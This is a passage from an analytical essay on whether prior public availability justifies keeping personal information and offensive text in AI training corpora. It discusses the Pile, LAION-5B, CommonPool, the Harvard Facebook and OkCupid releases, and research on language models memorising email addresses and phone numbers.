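Material can become public without its owner's involvement. The book collection Books3 comes from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and counts as public because somebody had made the copy easy to download. By the same reasoning, once someone leaks private messages, everyone who copies them afterwards can truthfully say they were already public.

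The consent standard also covers only authors. Court opinions meet all three standards, but judges write them, and the people whose divorces and debts they describe had no part in the decision to publish them. The same is true of patients in medical papers. A builder who used only the top tier would have a much better answer to writers who object, but could still have a corpus full of details about other people.

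### Whether disclosure makes up for leaving material in

Gao and colleagues think the best approach is "to *document* rather than *eliminate*" troubling material. They were building the Pile, a corpus for general-purpose models, and text that is unsuitable for one application may be necessary for another. Someone building a threat detector, for instance, needs examples of threats. They made exceptions, leaving several datasets out of the Pile.

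Documentation can justify leaving material in only if it is accurate. Biderman and colleagues answered "Not applicable" when asked whether anyone could identify individuals from the Pile. Later audits put the number of real email addresses in it at more than 12 million. Biderman and colleagues also wrote that they expected the Pile to contain some sensitive information, such as details of health and religion, but did not know how much. They thought it impractical to search every text systematically. A complete check would be impractical, but the later audits show that a search for common identifiers was feasible.

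Documentation also mainly helps developers rather than the people whose information is in the corpus. A developer who knows what the corpus contains can leave out a source or add a filter, but a woman whose address is in it is unlikely to read the datasheet. Nobody had notified the people whose information was in the Pile or given them a way to withdraw consent, and its builders had not analysed how the corpus might affect them.

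Openness lets outsiders check what a corpus contains. They could count the Pile's email addresses because they could download it, but they can't verify a company's claim that it has removed personal information from a private corpus. This is a good argument for describing and releasing a corpus, though a builder can do both after removing the addresses.

### Whether the person published it

A public page may contain information about someone who never chose to release it. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) write in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". Their examples are leaked emails, private conversations that someone has copied and passed on, social media posts made public by accident, and doxing, which is publishing someone's personal details to expose them.

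The Enron emails, one of the sources in the Pile, show that a person's information can become public without their involvement. US investigators obtained the emails of employees at Enron, an energy company, during a criminal inquiry, and the emails later became a standard research dataset. Brown and colleagues found one in which an employee sends his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. She did not work at Enron, write the message or release the archive. The employees at least know that their emails are in circulation, according to Gao and colleagues, but they also had no say in whether the emails were released.

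The corpus builders who say that people mostly publish willingly concede that some of their data may be private material made public by mistake or out of malice. They also mention personal notes, medical information and private letters that people uploaded because they thought the site was private. Their remedies are to exclude some malicious sites, filter out low-quality text and remove particular web addresses on request. None of these would reliably catch a well-written letter on a respectable site unless the person affected knew it was there and asked for its removal.

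Even if people willingly published the personal information on most pages, that wouldn't justify leaving everything in. A corpus builder can't tell from a text file who uploaded it, and the exceptions are likely to include the worst cases, such as social security numbers, which people don't usually publish themselves.

This objection is weaker against the claim that a copy adds little harm, because a stranger can read a doxed address no matter who posted it. But a builder who relies on that claim is assuming that the original page will stay up. Victims and moderators try especially hard to get doxing posts taken down, and if they succeed, the builder's copy is no longer redundant.

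### Whether publishing for one audience permits every use

People also publish things willingly for a particular audience. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy for such cases, called contextual integrity. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting where people shared it. In Brown and colleagues' summary, a flow has five features, and changing any of them could alter what people are entitled to expect.

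Suppose a woman writes in an open online support group that she had an epileptic seizure at work. She is both the subject and the sender, the group's readers are the recipients, and the type of information is medical. The transmission principle is the condition on which she shares it, perhaps that readers will use it to give her advice. When a builder copies the post into a corpus, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the builder becomes the sender, anyone who obtains the corpus becomes a recipient, and the condition on which she shared it no longer applies. The prior-availability argument considers only whether strangers could already open the page, which is just part of one feature, the recipients.

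A defender can reply that a changed flow is not necessarily wrong. The theory relies on the norms of the setting, and people disagree about what those are. Anyone who posts on an open page can expect strangers to read it and search engines to list it, so a builder might say that copying is normal on the web. That argument is convincing for a film review but much less so for the support group. It is also hard to apply to old posts. The Pile's comments from Hacker News, a technology forum, go back to October 2006, when hardly anyone writing there could have expected a company to train a chatbot on them.

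#### The Harvard Facebook profiles

Michael Zimmer, a privacy scholar, examined an early test of the argument in *But the data is already public* (2010). In September 2008, sociologists released data from the Facebook profiles of a whole year of students at an unnamed American college. Facebook and the college had agreed to the project, and an ethics board had approved it. The sociologists had removed names and required other researchers to apply for the data and promise not to identify anyone. Within days, Zimmer worked out that the college was Harvard, using only the public guide to the dataset and the researchers' remarks. The guide listed degree subjects that only Harvard offered in that form. It also showed that Delaware, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and Wyoming had one student each, so those students would be easy to single out.

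Jason Kaufman, who led the project, replied that the team had "not accessed any information not otherwise available on Facebook". He compared the work to sitting in a public square and taking notes on passers-by. Zimmer answered that an observer in a square sees only whoever happens to be there and can note little beyond their appearance. The sociologists had a list of students from the college, planned to collect their profiles every year for four years, and recorded details such as political views and sexual interests.

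Zimmer also found a flaw in the claim that the data was public. The team's assistants belonged to the Harvard network on Facebook, and at the time users could make their profiles visible only to that network. The assistants could view the profiles of 1,446 of the 1,640 students. Some of those profiles may have been closed to everyone outside Harvard, so the release could have made public information that students had deliberately kept within the college.

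A corpus builder could fairly reply that an ordinary web crawler does not log in, so it would not collect a profile that only Harvard members could open. Also, nobody showed that the release had harmed a student. Zimmer did not try to identify individuals, and the team withdrew the data soon after he named the college. The case is therefore better evidence that researchers misjudge what is public than that copying open web pages injures people. Zimmer's answer to the comparison with a public square applies only partly to web crawling. A crawler does not target a chosen group, but it does record what people wrote about themselves, which is far more than an observer in the square could learn.

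#### The OkCupid profiles

In May 2016, the Danish researchers Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær published data from almost 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid. The data included usernames, political leanings, drug use and intimate sexual details (Hackett, 2016, *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users*). The researchers had not asked the company or its users for permission, according to Privacy International's *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles*.

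The researchers defended the release in almost the same terms as Kaufman. The data "are or were already publicly available", they wrote, so the dataset "merely presents it in a more useful form". Zimmer (2016), in *Wired Editorial*, called this reasoning an all-too-familiar way to gloss over ethical concerns. The defence also covers data that "were" public, which could include profiles that users had since closed or deleted. And a form that is more useful to researchers may also be more useful to a blackmailer.

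The OkCupid dataset came down within days. Kirkegaard told Retraction Watch that the hosting site had removed it after OkCupid filed a copyright claim (*Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim*, 2016). The removal depended on the company's decision to act, not on a privacy ruling, and the users' own objections may have made no difference.

Builders of text corpora can argue that their case differs from the OkCupid data, which covered individual users and their answers to personal questions and so made it easy to look people up. The Pile's builders removed the metadata and shuffled the documents, and a search engine would be a better way to learn about a neighbour. This is a good reply to concerns about casual snooping, but a weaker one if someone is willing to build an index, which makes even a very large corpus quick to search.

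#### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues draw the strictest conclusion from these problems, arguing that developers who want to guarantee privacy should train only on text that its authors explicitly intended for fully public use, now and in the future. They place Wikipedia at the public end of the scale and a person's search history at the private end. They don't think individual consent would solve the problem, because one person's secret is often in other people's messages. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie, so deleting everything Alice wrote would leave Bob's message in the data.

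The main difficulty is applying the rule, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that text meant for the public is hard to separate out. Web pages have no label showing whether their authors meant them for the public. If builders excluded every unclear page, they would lose most forum posts and reviews and be left largely with encyclopaedias, official documents and professional writing.

The rule also needs to specify whose intention counts. Someone who doxes a former partner intends the post for the public, but Brown and colleagues clearly don't want developers to train on it. To exclude it, the rule would have to depend on the subject's wishes as well, but then it would also exclude news reports that politicians don't want people to read. The proposal works better as a way to choose sources than as a test for individual pages. A developer can reasonably include an encyclopaedia and leave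 out a support group without knowing what each contributor intended.

### Whether only added harm counts

Zimmer objects to treating privacy as only a matter of harm, as Kaufman did when he asked what hackers might want to do with the students' data. Zimmer instead bases privacy on dignity, following the legal scholar Edward Bloustein. On this view, taking people's details out of the setting they chose and gathering them in a database for outsiders to examine is an affront even if nobody misuses the data, because the people lose control over where their information goes.

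The best reply to the dignity view is that it would condemn too much. Historians collect the letters of people who never expected it, and linguists count words in old forum posts, yet few people think either group wrongs the writers. A defender can answer that the affront is slight when a linguist counts how often people use a word, but serious when a stranger stores someone's sexual history under their username. If so, the view gives builders a reason to remove intimate details about identifiable people, but little reason to remove a plumber's phone number.

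Even people who care only about harm should be careful with the claim that a copy adds little, because a small risk to each person can add up across a large corpus. Suppose that the 12.6 million email addresses that Subramani and colleagues estimated for the Pile belonged to 12.6 million different people, and that the copy gave each of them an extra one in 100,000 chance of suffering a serious fraud. The copy would then lead to about 126 more victims. The rate is invented, and many of the real addresses belong to offices or occur more than once, but the harm a copy adds has to be little in total, not just for each person. The real risk depends on how much easier copying and gathering make the information to find.

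Every builder can also use the same argument. If fifty builders each release a copy of the same leaked file, each can say that 49 other copies exist and that its own makes almost no difference. All fifty may be right, but together they have made the file impossible to withdraw. Gao and colleagues reasoned this way when they compared their use of the five collections with the harm "already done by the widespread publication of these datasets", and the Pile then became one of the places where people could get the collections.

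### What filtering costs

Gao and colleagues give some evidence that filtering can make a corpus less varied. They trained three models of the same design, each on about 40 gigabytes of text from a different source. The sources were the Pile, unfiltered English Common Crawl pages, and CC-100, a version of Common Crawl that keeps text resembling Wikipedia. They then measured how well each model predicted unseen text from the Pile, in bits per byte (lower is better). The model trained on the Pile predictably scored best, at 0.94. The unfiltered pages gave 1.13 and CC-100 gave 1.33, so the filtered web text did worse than the unfiltered on this test, though it did better on two standard language tests. Gao and colleagues suggest that CC-100's filter had removed too much text that was unlike Wikipedia, and they advise builders to filter Common Crawl with caution.

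However, the experiment is about filtering for quality, which discards whole documents. A builder can instead remove an email address by masking it, replacing it with a placeholder and keeping the rest of the page. Loss of variety is a minor worry with masking, but a serious one if a builder deletes every page that contains a personal detail, because that would remove most forum threads and leave the shop pages.

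The difficulty of filtering depends on what the builder wants to remove. Software finds email addresses quickly and fairly accurately, so there is little excuse for leaving them in. There is more reason to leave in names and life stories, because they are harder to find and removing them would spoil news reports and biographies. The argument for leaving public text unfiltered is strongest for names in the news, which are hard to remove and often belong to people who are already well known. It is weakest for the contact details of private individuals, which a builder could mask easily.

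### Why offensive content needs a different argument

Whether text was already public matters much less for offensive content than for personal information, because most abuse reveals no private information. Vera Nieto and colleagues defended their photography dataset on the grounds that nothing in it was confidential. That addresses a concern about privacy, but a slur is just as offensive if it was already public.

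The argument is stronger for offensive content in one respect. An insult hurts people who read it, and almost nobody except auditors and annotators reads a pretraining corpus. A racist comment probably reaches fewer people in a file of several hundred gigabytes than on the forum where someone posted it. If readers were the only concern, the copy would add little harm.

But developers use the corpus to train models, and a model may produce new abuse aimed at people who were never on the forum. The fact that the original comment was public doesn't justify this. The relevant questions are what the model learns and which groups suffer for it, and a model can learn something harmful even from text without insults. Gao and colleagues looked for words that occurred unusually often in the same sentence as phrases such as "black man" or "white woman". The four most strongly associated with Black people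 were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". "Radical" often occurred with "Muslim". Average sentiment, a score for how positive the surrounding words are, was negative for every racial group and lowest for Black people. Gao and colleagues suspect that news descriptions of suspects account for some of this. Each report may be accurate and inoffensive by itself, but the association exists only in the collection as a whole.

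Gao and colleagues call it "unproductive" to tackle offensive output through the training set. They compare a model to a person who reads something racist and decides not to adopt its views, though they admitted in the same passage that the technology was not yet at that stage. This argument for leaving offensive text in does not depend on the text already being public. Whether their approach is right depends on how models trained with and without such text behave, and the text's presence on the web is not evidence either way.

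Some abusive text also contains personal information, as when a commenter accuses a named neighbour of a crime or threatens to visit a particular address. The person targeted has the same interest in keeping the name and address out of the corpus as anyone else whose details a stranger has posted. Masking those details protects that person even if the builder keeps the rest of the comment.

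## The objection that redistribution widens access

The prior-availability argument depends on the claim that one more copy of a public page adds little to the harm the page already does. The redistribution objection is that copying, gathering and re-releasing public material lets more people find and use it, for longer. Someone can make this objection while accepting that every item in a corpus was public, because public pages differ in how easy they are to find. Some come up in any search for a person's name, while others are seen by almost nobody, and a copy can make an obscure page much easier to find.

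A builder who copies such pages gathers scattered items into one collection, which the builder or someone else can make searchable. Publishing the collection brings in users who would never have visited the original pages, often under a licence that invites reuse. The copy also stays in circulation after the original has gone. The histories of two image collections, LAION-5B and CommonPool, provide evidence on each of these claims.

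### Practical obscurity

Most public information about ordinary people is hard to find, and they rely on that. In *The Public Information Fallacy*, Hartzog (2019) gives the example of people who discuss sensitive matters over dinner in a restaurant. Anyone at the next table could listen, but strangers rarely bother, and the conversation seldom goes further. Hartzog calls this protection obscurity. It depends on how easily others can search for the information, how long it lasts, whether they can understand it and connect it to a person, and how much effort and prior knowledge they bring. A phone number in a forum post from 2009 is obscure because a stranger would have to know the forum and the username to find it.

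The US Supreme Court relied on this protection, usually called "practical obscurity" in law, in a 1989 case. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal records of several brothers named Medico. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the press group that lost the case, the FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but withheld the "rap sheet", a list of arrests and convictions, of the last living brother, Charles. The journalists argued that nobody could have a privacy interest in a summary of public records. The Court disagreed, distinguishing records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country from "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". It concluded that the privacy interest in keeping rap sheets practically obscure "will always be high", as quoted in *FOIA Update*, a Department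 of Justice bulletin for federal agencies.

*The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025) argues that the ruling applies to scraping, the automated copying of web pages, because scrapers also build large collections of public data. The comparison is only partly convincing. A corpus builder does bring together items that someone would otherwise have to hunt for in many places. But a rap sheet lists one man's arrests under his name, whereas a corpus mixes his forum posts with billions of unrelated pages, so it is little like a summary until somebody sorts or searches it by person. The Court was also deciding what a government agency had to disclose, not what private developers may copy. Its reasoning is still useful because it explains how gathering public facts can harm someone even if each fact was open to anyone.

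### The public information fallacy

The fallacy in Hartzog's title is to treat "public" as an objective category with an agreed definition. Hartzog finds three ways of using the word. It can describe the information, meaning that anyone could get it, that many people know it, or that society has an interest in it. It can be an official label, as with public records. Or it can mean "not private", which doesn't resolve the dispute, because whether someone has a privacy interest is the question in dispute.

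Whether the résumés in CommonPool were already public depends on what "public" means. Anyone could open the images, but few people knew what was in them, no authority had declared them public records, and many of their owners probably wanted only employers to read them.

Corpus builders who call information "public" usually mean that anyone could get it. Hartzog points out that this is the broadest meaning of the word, since it covers everything that somebody could have seen, even if nobody did. Some American courts have accepted it. In 2009 a California appeals court heard the case of a woman who had posted an ode about the town of Coalinga on the social network MySpace, on a page that included her picture. Someone else then disclosed her surname. The court held that this only gave further publicity to information that was already public, which is essentially the prior-availability argument.

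The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, applies a stricter test for whether information requested from a public body is already in the public domain. As Hartzog describes it, the information "must be available in practice, not just in theory". A member of the public who is interested enough to run some searches, but has no special knowledge or research skills, must be able to find it at the time of the request. A plumber's number on the plumber's own website would pass, but the number in the old forum post probably wouldn't, and neither would anything on a page that has since disappeared. A builder can't run searches for billions of items, but could apply the test to kinds of source, by checking whether an ordinary search would find a typical post from a given forum.

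A builder can also answer Hartzog without using the word "public", because the prior-availability argument rests only on the claim that the copy makes the information hardly any easier to find and use. If that is true of a particular item, it doesn't matter in which sense the item is public. Hartzog's criticism defeats the bare assertion that something was already public, but not this fuller argument, which depends on the practical effect of copying.

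### Gathering and searching

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a table of about five billion links to web images, each with a caption. CommonPool followed in April 2023 with 12.8 billion links, many of them also in LAION-5B because both collections drew on Common Crawl. CommonPool's curators evidently accepted that a copy could widen access, since they described their safeguards, such as face blurring, as a way to "prevent making sensitive content more accessible".

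The curators also added information that was not on the original pages. CommonPool includes the coordinates of every face its software detected, so that the download program can blur those faces. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can use the same coordinates to cut the faces out. The download program also extracts camera data hidden in the image files, such as locations, and stores it alongside the pictures.

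Gathering public images into a large collection can also create a risk that no single image poses. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped more than three billion images to build a face recognition system that police forces around the world used. Solove and Hartzog note that the company defended itself by saying it searched only publicly available data. Each picture may well have been public, but nobody could have identified a stranger in the street by looking at one web page. Clearview did its own scraping, so its case is not evidence that open datasets cause this harm.

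Search tools can widen access further, as LAION-5B shows. Its creators offered a public tool that let people search the dataset's images by text. They presented it as a privacy measure because people could use it to find their own pictures and ask for their removal. One person found photographs from their own medical records and wanted them taken down. According to Hong and colleagues, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, since the curators were "not hosting any of these images".

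That reply was accurate, because deleting a link does not take a picture offline. But LAION's table and search tool led people to a picture they would probably never have come across on the hosting site, and LAION could have stopped that by deleting the link.

Strangers could use the tool as easily as the people in the pictures could. Its public website is no longer accessible, but the code is available, so anyone with the skill can run it on their own computer. For a photograph with a name beside it, an ordinary search engine would often work as well. The tool would help more with a picture that has no useful text around it, such as an unlabelled medical photograph, because it compares the search words with the image itself.

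### New users and an open licence

CommonPool and the smaller datasets released with it had 2.2 million downloads by the time of the audit by Hong and colleagues, according to Hugging Face, which distributes them. Half a million of these came in October 2024 alone. There were probably far fewer users than downloads, because one team may download a dataset many times, and so many downloads in one month look more like automated jobs than a rush of new users. Many users will also have taken only a small version. But even if only one download in a hundred came from a separate user, 22,000 people or organisations would have obtained links from the collection.

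The curators said that CommonPool was meant for academic research and that they did not condone its use to train deployed models. Yet they released it under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the material, even commercially, if they credit the source. A company could therefore train a product on CommonPool against the curators' wishes without breaking their licence. Hong and colleagues found messages on the project's support page from people who said they were downloading the data for a company, though it was unclear whether they wanted it for research or a product. Since many developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders can't tell whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool.

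There is better evidence for LAION-5B. Its creators advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of how the resulting models behaved. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, three image generators with millions of users, have disclosed that they trained on parts of it. Some of them may have done that study first, but a dataset intended for research was still used to build commercial products.

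The licence also applies only to the table of links and captions, and other people own the rights to the pictures. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supply the most images to the English-language part of CommonPool. These domains account for about 45% of the English samples, and 60% of their samples come from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. At least a quarter of the English part therefore comes from sites that forbid scraping, which is how every user has to collect the images. These terms mostly express the wishes of the site's owner, which may have little to do with those of the people in the pictures, but a user who reads only the licence could easily conclude that nobody objects.

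### Copies that outlast the original

People who post something often expect to be able to take it back. Solove and Hartzog cite research showing that people value the ability to delete their data. They also cite studies in which participants wanted to share things on social media but were reluctant to let others download them. Once an unknown scraper has a copy, even a legal right to deletion helps little, because the person who posted it doesn't know whom to ask.

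Hong and colleagues found a military document that showed someone's social security number. They traced it to a social media account in that person's name, but CommonPool's link led to a second copy on an image-hosting site. The owner could have deleted the original post and CommonPool's link would still have worked. Of the 168 résumés they confirmed, 134 were on domains that serve images for Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, and pictures on the first two are often copies of something posted elsewhere. A builder could fairly answer that other people made these copies before CommonPool existed, but CommonPool gave its users a direct route to them.

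#### What the dead links show

CommonPool's links give a rough idea of how much material becomes unavailable within two years. The curators had downloaded every image by March 2023. When Hong and colleagues tried a sample of 12.8 million links in April 2025, 21.4% failed.

| Result | Share | Approximate number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Failed for any reason | 21.4% of the sample | 2,740,000 |
| Dead or broken link | 35.4% of failures | 970,000 |
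| Server refused permission | 19.0% of failures | 520,000 |
| Image carried a tag forbidding crawlers | 1.9% of failures | 51,000 |

Multiplying 12.8 million by 0.214 and then by 0.19 gives about 520,000 refusals, or 4% of the sample. If the same share holds for the full collection, about 520 million of its links now lead to a refusal. In a separate attempt, Lee and colleagues could download 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images, so about 23% of the links failed for them.

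The 520,000 refusals don't show how many people changed their minds. A server can refuse a program and still let in a person with a browser, and some of the refused images did appear when Hong and colleagues opened them by hand. The company that hosts the image is also usually the one refusing, and it may have blocked all crawlers to save money or protect its business without asking anyone who uploaded a picture.

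Login pages are also hard to interpret. One website that supplied 0.4% of CommonPool, or around 50 million images in the full collection, now shows visitors a login page. The owner may have added it since 2023, or it may always have been there while the image files stayed open to anyone with the exact address.

The 970,000 dead links are no easier to interpret. Some people will have deleted a picture because they regretted posting it, but links also break when a shop closes or a company redesigns its website. Images whose captions mentioned credit cards or social security numbers failed to download more often than average, as one would expect if people remove such pictures once they notice them, but the difference was small. The test therefore doesn't measure how many people withdrew something. It does show that the claim that anyone can still get the material from the original page becomes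 less true every year. For about one image in five in this sample, the claim was already false, at least for automated downloading.

#### Links and stored text

CommonPool is a table of links, so deleting a picture at its source still has some effect. Anyone who downloads the collection afterwards will not get the picture unless another link leads to a copy. The owner of the web address can also replace the picture with a different image. However, the caption stays in the table, even if it names a sick child, and people who downloaded the picture earlier still have it.

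A text corpus such as the Pile stores the words themselves, so if someone deletes a forum post about their depression, everyone who later downloads the corpus still gets the full post. If the source pages of a text corpus disappeared at the same rate as CommonPool's images, about a fifth would be gone after two years, and the corpus would be one of the few places where people could still read them. The redistribution objection is therefore stronger against text corpora than against collections of links, although the best-documented evidence for it comes from links.

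Builders of text corpora, like those of the image collections, can release only addresses or post numbers, as Vera Nieto and colleagues did for posts from a Reddit photography forum. But such a collection loses items over time, so two teams who download it a year apart get different data and cannot exactly repeat each other's experiments. Each new user also has to crawl the sites again, which costs the sites money.

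### Whether search engines already expose the same pages

A builder can reply that search engines had already made most people easy to look up before anyone built a corpus. This is convincing for material that anyone can find on a live page by searching for a person's name, such as a business listing, a university staff page or a news report.

Solove and Hartzog object that search engines, unlike other scrapers, give something in return for the data. Many site owners welcome a search engine's crawler because they want people to find their pages. That is a good point about fairness, but it has little to do with access, since a stalker who finds an address doesn't care whether the site benefited. A more relevant difference is that search engines keep revisiting the web. They normally drop deleted pages from their results after a while, but a corpus that people have already downloaded stays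 the same. The reply therefore fails for deleted material. It is also weak for pages that a search engine lists but that nobody would find without knowing an old username.

Common Crawl is a better precedent for the builder of a corpus than a search engine is, because its snapshots also preserve pages that have since disappeared. As long as anyone can download those snapshots, a corpus made from them keeps very little that would otherwise be lost, but it is easier to search. Someone looking for a person's name in a snapshot would first have to process and index an enormous number of pages, whereas the builder of a corpus has already extracted the text and removed the duplicates. That makes no practical difference to a plumber whose number is on a live website, but it makes a deleted post about someone's illness considerably easier to find.

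### Whether anyone reads a corpus

Almost nobody reads a training corpus, so a builder can also reply that the people in it remain obscure. This works well for material that does harm only if somebody happens to read it, such as an embarrassing story without names.

The reply fails for any information that software can extract. A spammer could search the Pile for email addresses as Subramani and colleagues did, and the false matches would hardly matter. Free software can also read the numbers on photographed credit cards. The reply also fails for someone whose former partner is searching for them, since the partner needs to find only one page.

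### Profiles from scattered facts

Personal facts scattered across websites used to be fairly safe because connecting them took patience. Suppose one site lists a woman's name and town in the results of a charity run, another has her posts about a rare illness under a username, and a third shows the same username next to a photograph of her street. A determined investigator could always have connected the three, but few people would have spent days doing it. A language model that can search the web can now do much of this work.

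Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call this "direct attribute aggregation" and list it as one of five kinds of privacy incident involving language models. People can be at risk without ever having used a language model, because the facts come from public pages. In their example, ChatGPT's deep research feature, which searches the web and compiles a report, found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code, where ordinary visitors would not see it. People often use such details to answer the security questions that reset a password.

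This is a single example, and Mireshghallah and Li did not measure how often such searches succeed or what they cost. Little other research fills this gap. They reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and machine learning from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for users' conversations. Less than 8% covered all the other risks, including this one. Still, the example shows that a publicly available tool could find a detail that most human searchers would have missed, even if the user didn't know where to look.

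This evidence has mixed implications for the redistribution objection. The tool searched the live web and needed no corpus. If anyone can get a profile of a stranger by asking for one, another copy of the live pages widens access even less, which strengthens the prior-availability argument for those pages. But people can also run a language model over a downloaded corpus, where it could find posts that their authors have deleted, and no website could detect or block the searches. The greatest added risk is therefore to people who have tried to withdraw something, especially if the corpus keeps the usernames that connect their posts.

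### What outsiders can check

The history of LAION-5B strongly supports the argument that open release lets outsiders find problems that the builders missed. In December 2023 LAION withdrew the dataset after an outside researcher found that it contained links to illegal images of child abuse. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a new version without the detected links.

The withdrawal also shows the drawback of open release, since it did not affect the copies people had already downloaded or the models developers had already trained. By removing those links, LAION showed that it could delete particular entries from its table, which makes its answer to the person with the medical photographs look weaker.

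The case for letting outsiders see the original material is strongest for offensive content. An auditor has to read a comment to decide whether a classifier correctly labeled it hateful, which is impossible if a placeholder has replaced the comment. The case is also reasonable for names in news reports, which researchers need to study who appears in a corpus and how.

The case is much weaker for credit card numbers and private home addresses. If the builder masks these before release, auditors can still count the placeholders and search for items that the filter missed. Medical photographs are harder, because someone may need to see the picture to know what it is. But under gated access, the builder can show the pictures to a few approved auditors without giving them to everyone who downloads the collection.

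## Whether trained models repeat personal information

A model trained on an unfiltered corpus can also spread personal information to people who never download the corpus. Researchers had shown by 2021 that language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, including contact details. They call this memorisation.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that it predicts each training document slightly better. The model doesn't keep a copy of the corpus, but for some strings the adjustments add up until it can reproduce them exactly. Estimates of how often this happens with email addresses range from almost never to about one in five, depending largely on how researchers test for it.

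### Completion, association and unprompted output

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, distinguish three kinds of memorisation. In verbatim memorisation, the model produces a phone number when given the words that came just before it in the training data. In associative memorisation, it produces the number when given only the owner's name, or the name and one other detail. In the third kind, it produces somebody's real number in reply to a general request such as "Please list some phone numbers". Luo and colleagues call this extractable memorisation, though "unprompted output" is clearer because other researchers use "extractable" more broadly.

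Verbatim memorisation is the easiest form to test, but it usually matters least to the person concerned. A stranger who can prompt a model with the sentences before a phone number normally already has the page with the number on it, unless the page has disappeared and only part of it survives elsewhere. Association, where a model links a name to other personal details, is a greater danger to a woman whose former partner knows her name and wants her address. Unprompted output mostly affects people nobody was looking for, who may start getting calls from strangers.

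A model can do badly on one of these tests and well on another. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a study from the same year by Sander and colleagues, which found that how much a model memorises verbatim doesn't necessarily predict what people can extract from it with ordinary questions. Much of the evidence concerns verbatim completion, so it is an uncertain guide to the risk from association.

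### Completing passages from the Pile

Subramani and colleagues tested whether six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile, would reproduce the 483 items they had confirmed by hand in their audit of that corpus. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and used greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token. They counted an item as reproduced only if the model generated it exactly. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%.

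| Parameters | Email addresses (214) | IP addresses (127) | US and Canadian phone numbers (61) | The same, with +1 (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

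The item counts in the column headings are derived from the published percentages. The largest model reproduced 42 of the 214 email addresses, a rate with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. It reproduced only six of the 142 phone numbers. A single phone number changes the figures in the last two columns by more than a percentage point, so the table can't show whether larger models memorise more phone numbers.

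Subramani and colleagues also scored near misses by counting the character changes needed to turn the output into the right answer. With a prompt of only ten tokens, the largest model scored 0.34 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. They treat this as evidence that short prompts are enough to extract personal information, but a wrong answer can score higher than that. If the right answer is heron52@gmail.com and the model produces annie88@gmail.com, it scores at least 0.59 for somebody else's address, so the exact matches are much better evidence.

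Even the exact matches probably overstate the share of people affected. The researchers sampled from all the detector's hits, so within each kind of source an address that occurs a thousand times was a thousand times as likely to be sampled as one that occurs once. The 20% is therefore a share of occurrences. Because models memorise repeated strings more easily, the model can probably reproduce a smaller share of distinct addresses.

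Subramani and colleagues also did not check whether the prompt already contained the answer. The Pile includes the Enron emails, and in an email thread the same address can appear several times within 80 tokens, so a model could copy it from the prompt without having memorised it.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

Luo and colleagues designed a measure for this problem and called it the cue. It is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they calculate this separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, leaving out endings such as ".com", and then average the two results, weighted by the length of each part.

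Suppose a page says "For bookings, write to Orla Fenwick at" and then gives the invented address orla.fenwick@gmail.com. The prompt contains all 11 letters of "orlafenwick" in order, but the longest match for "gmail" is one letter, so the cue is (11 + 1)/16, or 0.75. A model could produce this address without having seen it, because many people have a Gmail address made from their name. If the address were heron52@gmail.com, the cue would be (1 + 1)/12, or about 0.17. A model that produced that address after the same words would almost certainly have learned it in training.

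The researchers used about 48,750 passages in 32 languages to test three multilingual models trained on mC4, a web corpus. Each passage contained an email address and a phone number near each other, and a name that could be matched to them. The models received the 100 tokens before the email address or phone number. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The smallest, with 560 million, reproduced 0.23% and 0.03%.

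For the largest model, the cue averaged 0.90 for the addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for the ones it missed. When Luo and colleagues counted only addresses with a cue below 0.5, the hit rate fell almost to zero. Many of the phone numbers differed by only a digit or two from one in the prompt, because the page listed a fax number or another extension just before them. Half of the largest model's 118 phone hits were in French, which the researchers attribute to many nearly identical numbers.

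Even with a high cue, a model may have memorised an address that resembles its owner's name rather than guessed it. Luo and colleagues therefore collected 16,826 further examples and removed every email address that also occurred in the training data. At each level of cue, the models reconstructed these unseen addresses about as often as the ones from training. This is the study's strongest evidence, because it suggests that an address's presence in the corpus hardly affected whether a model could produce it.

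There were a few exceptions among the nearly 50,000 passages. The largest model reproduced one Belarusian email address with a cue of 0 and one English phone number with a cue of 0.20, which are hard to explain as guesses.

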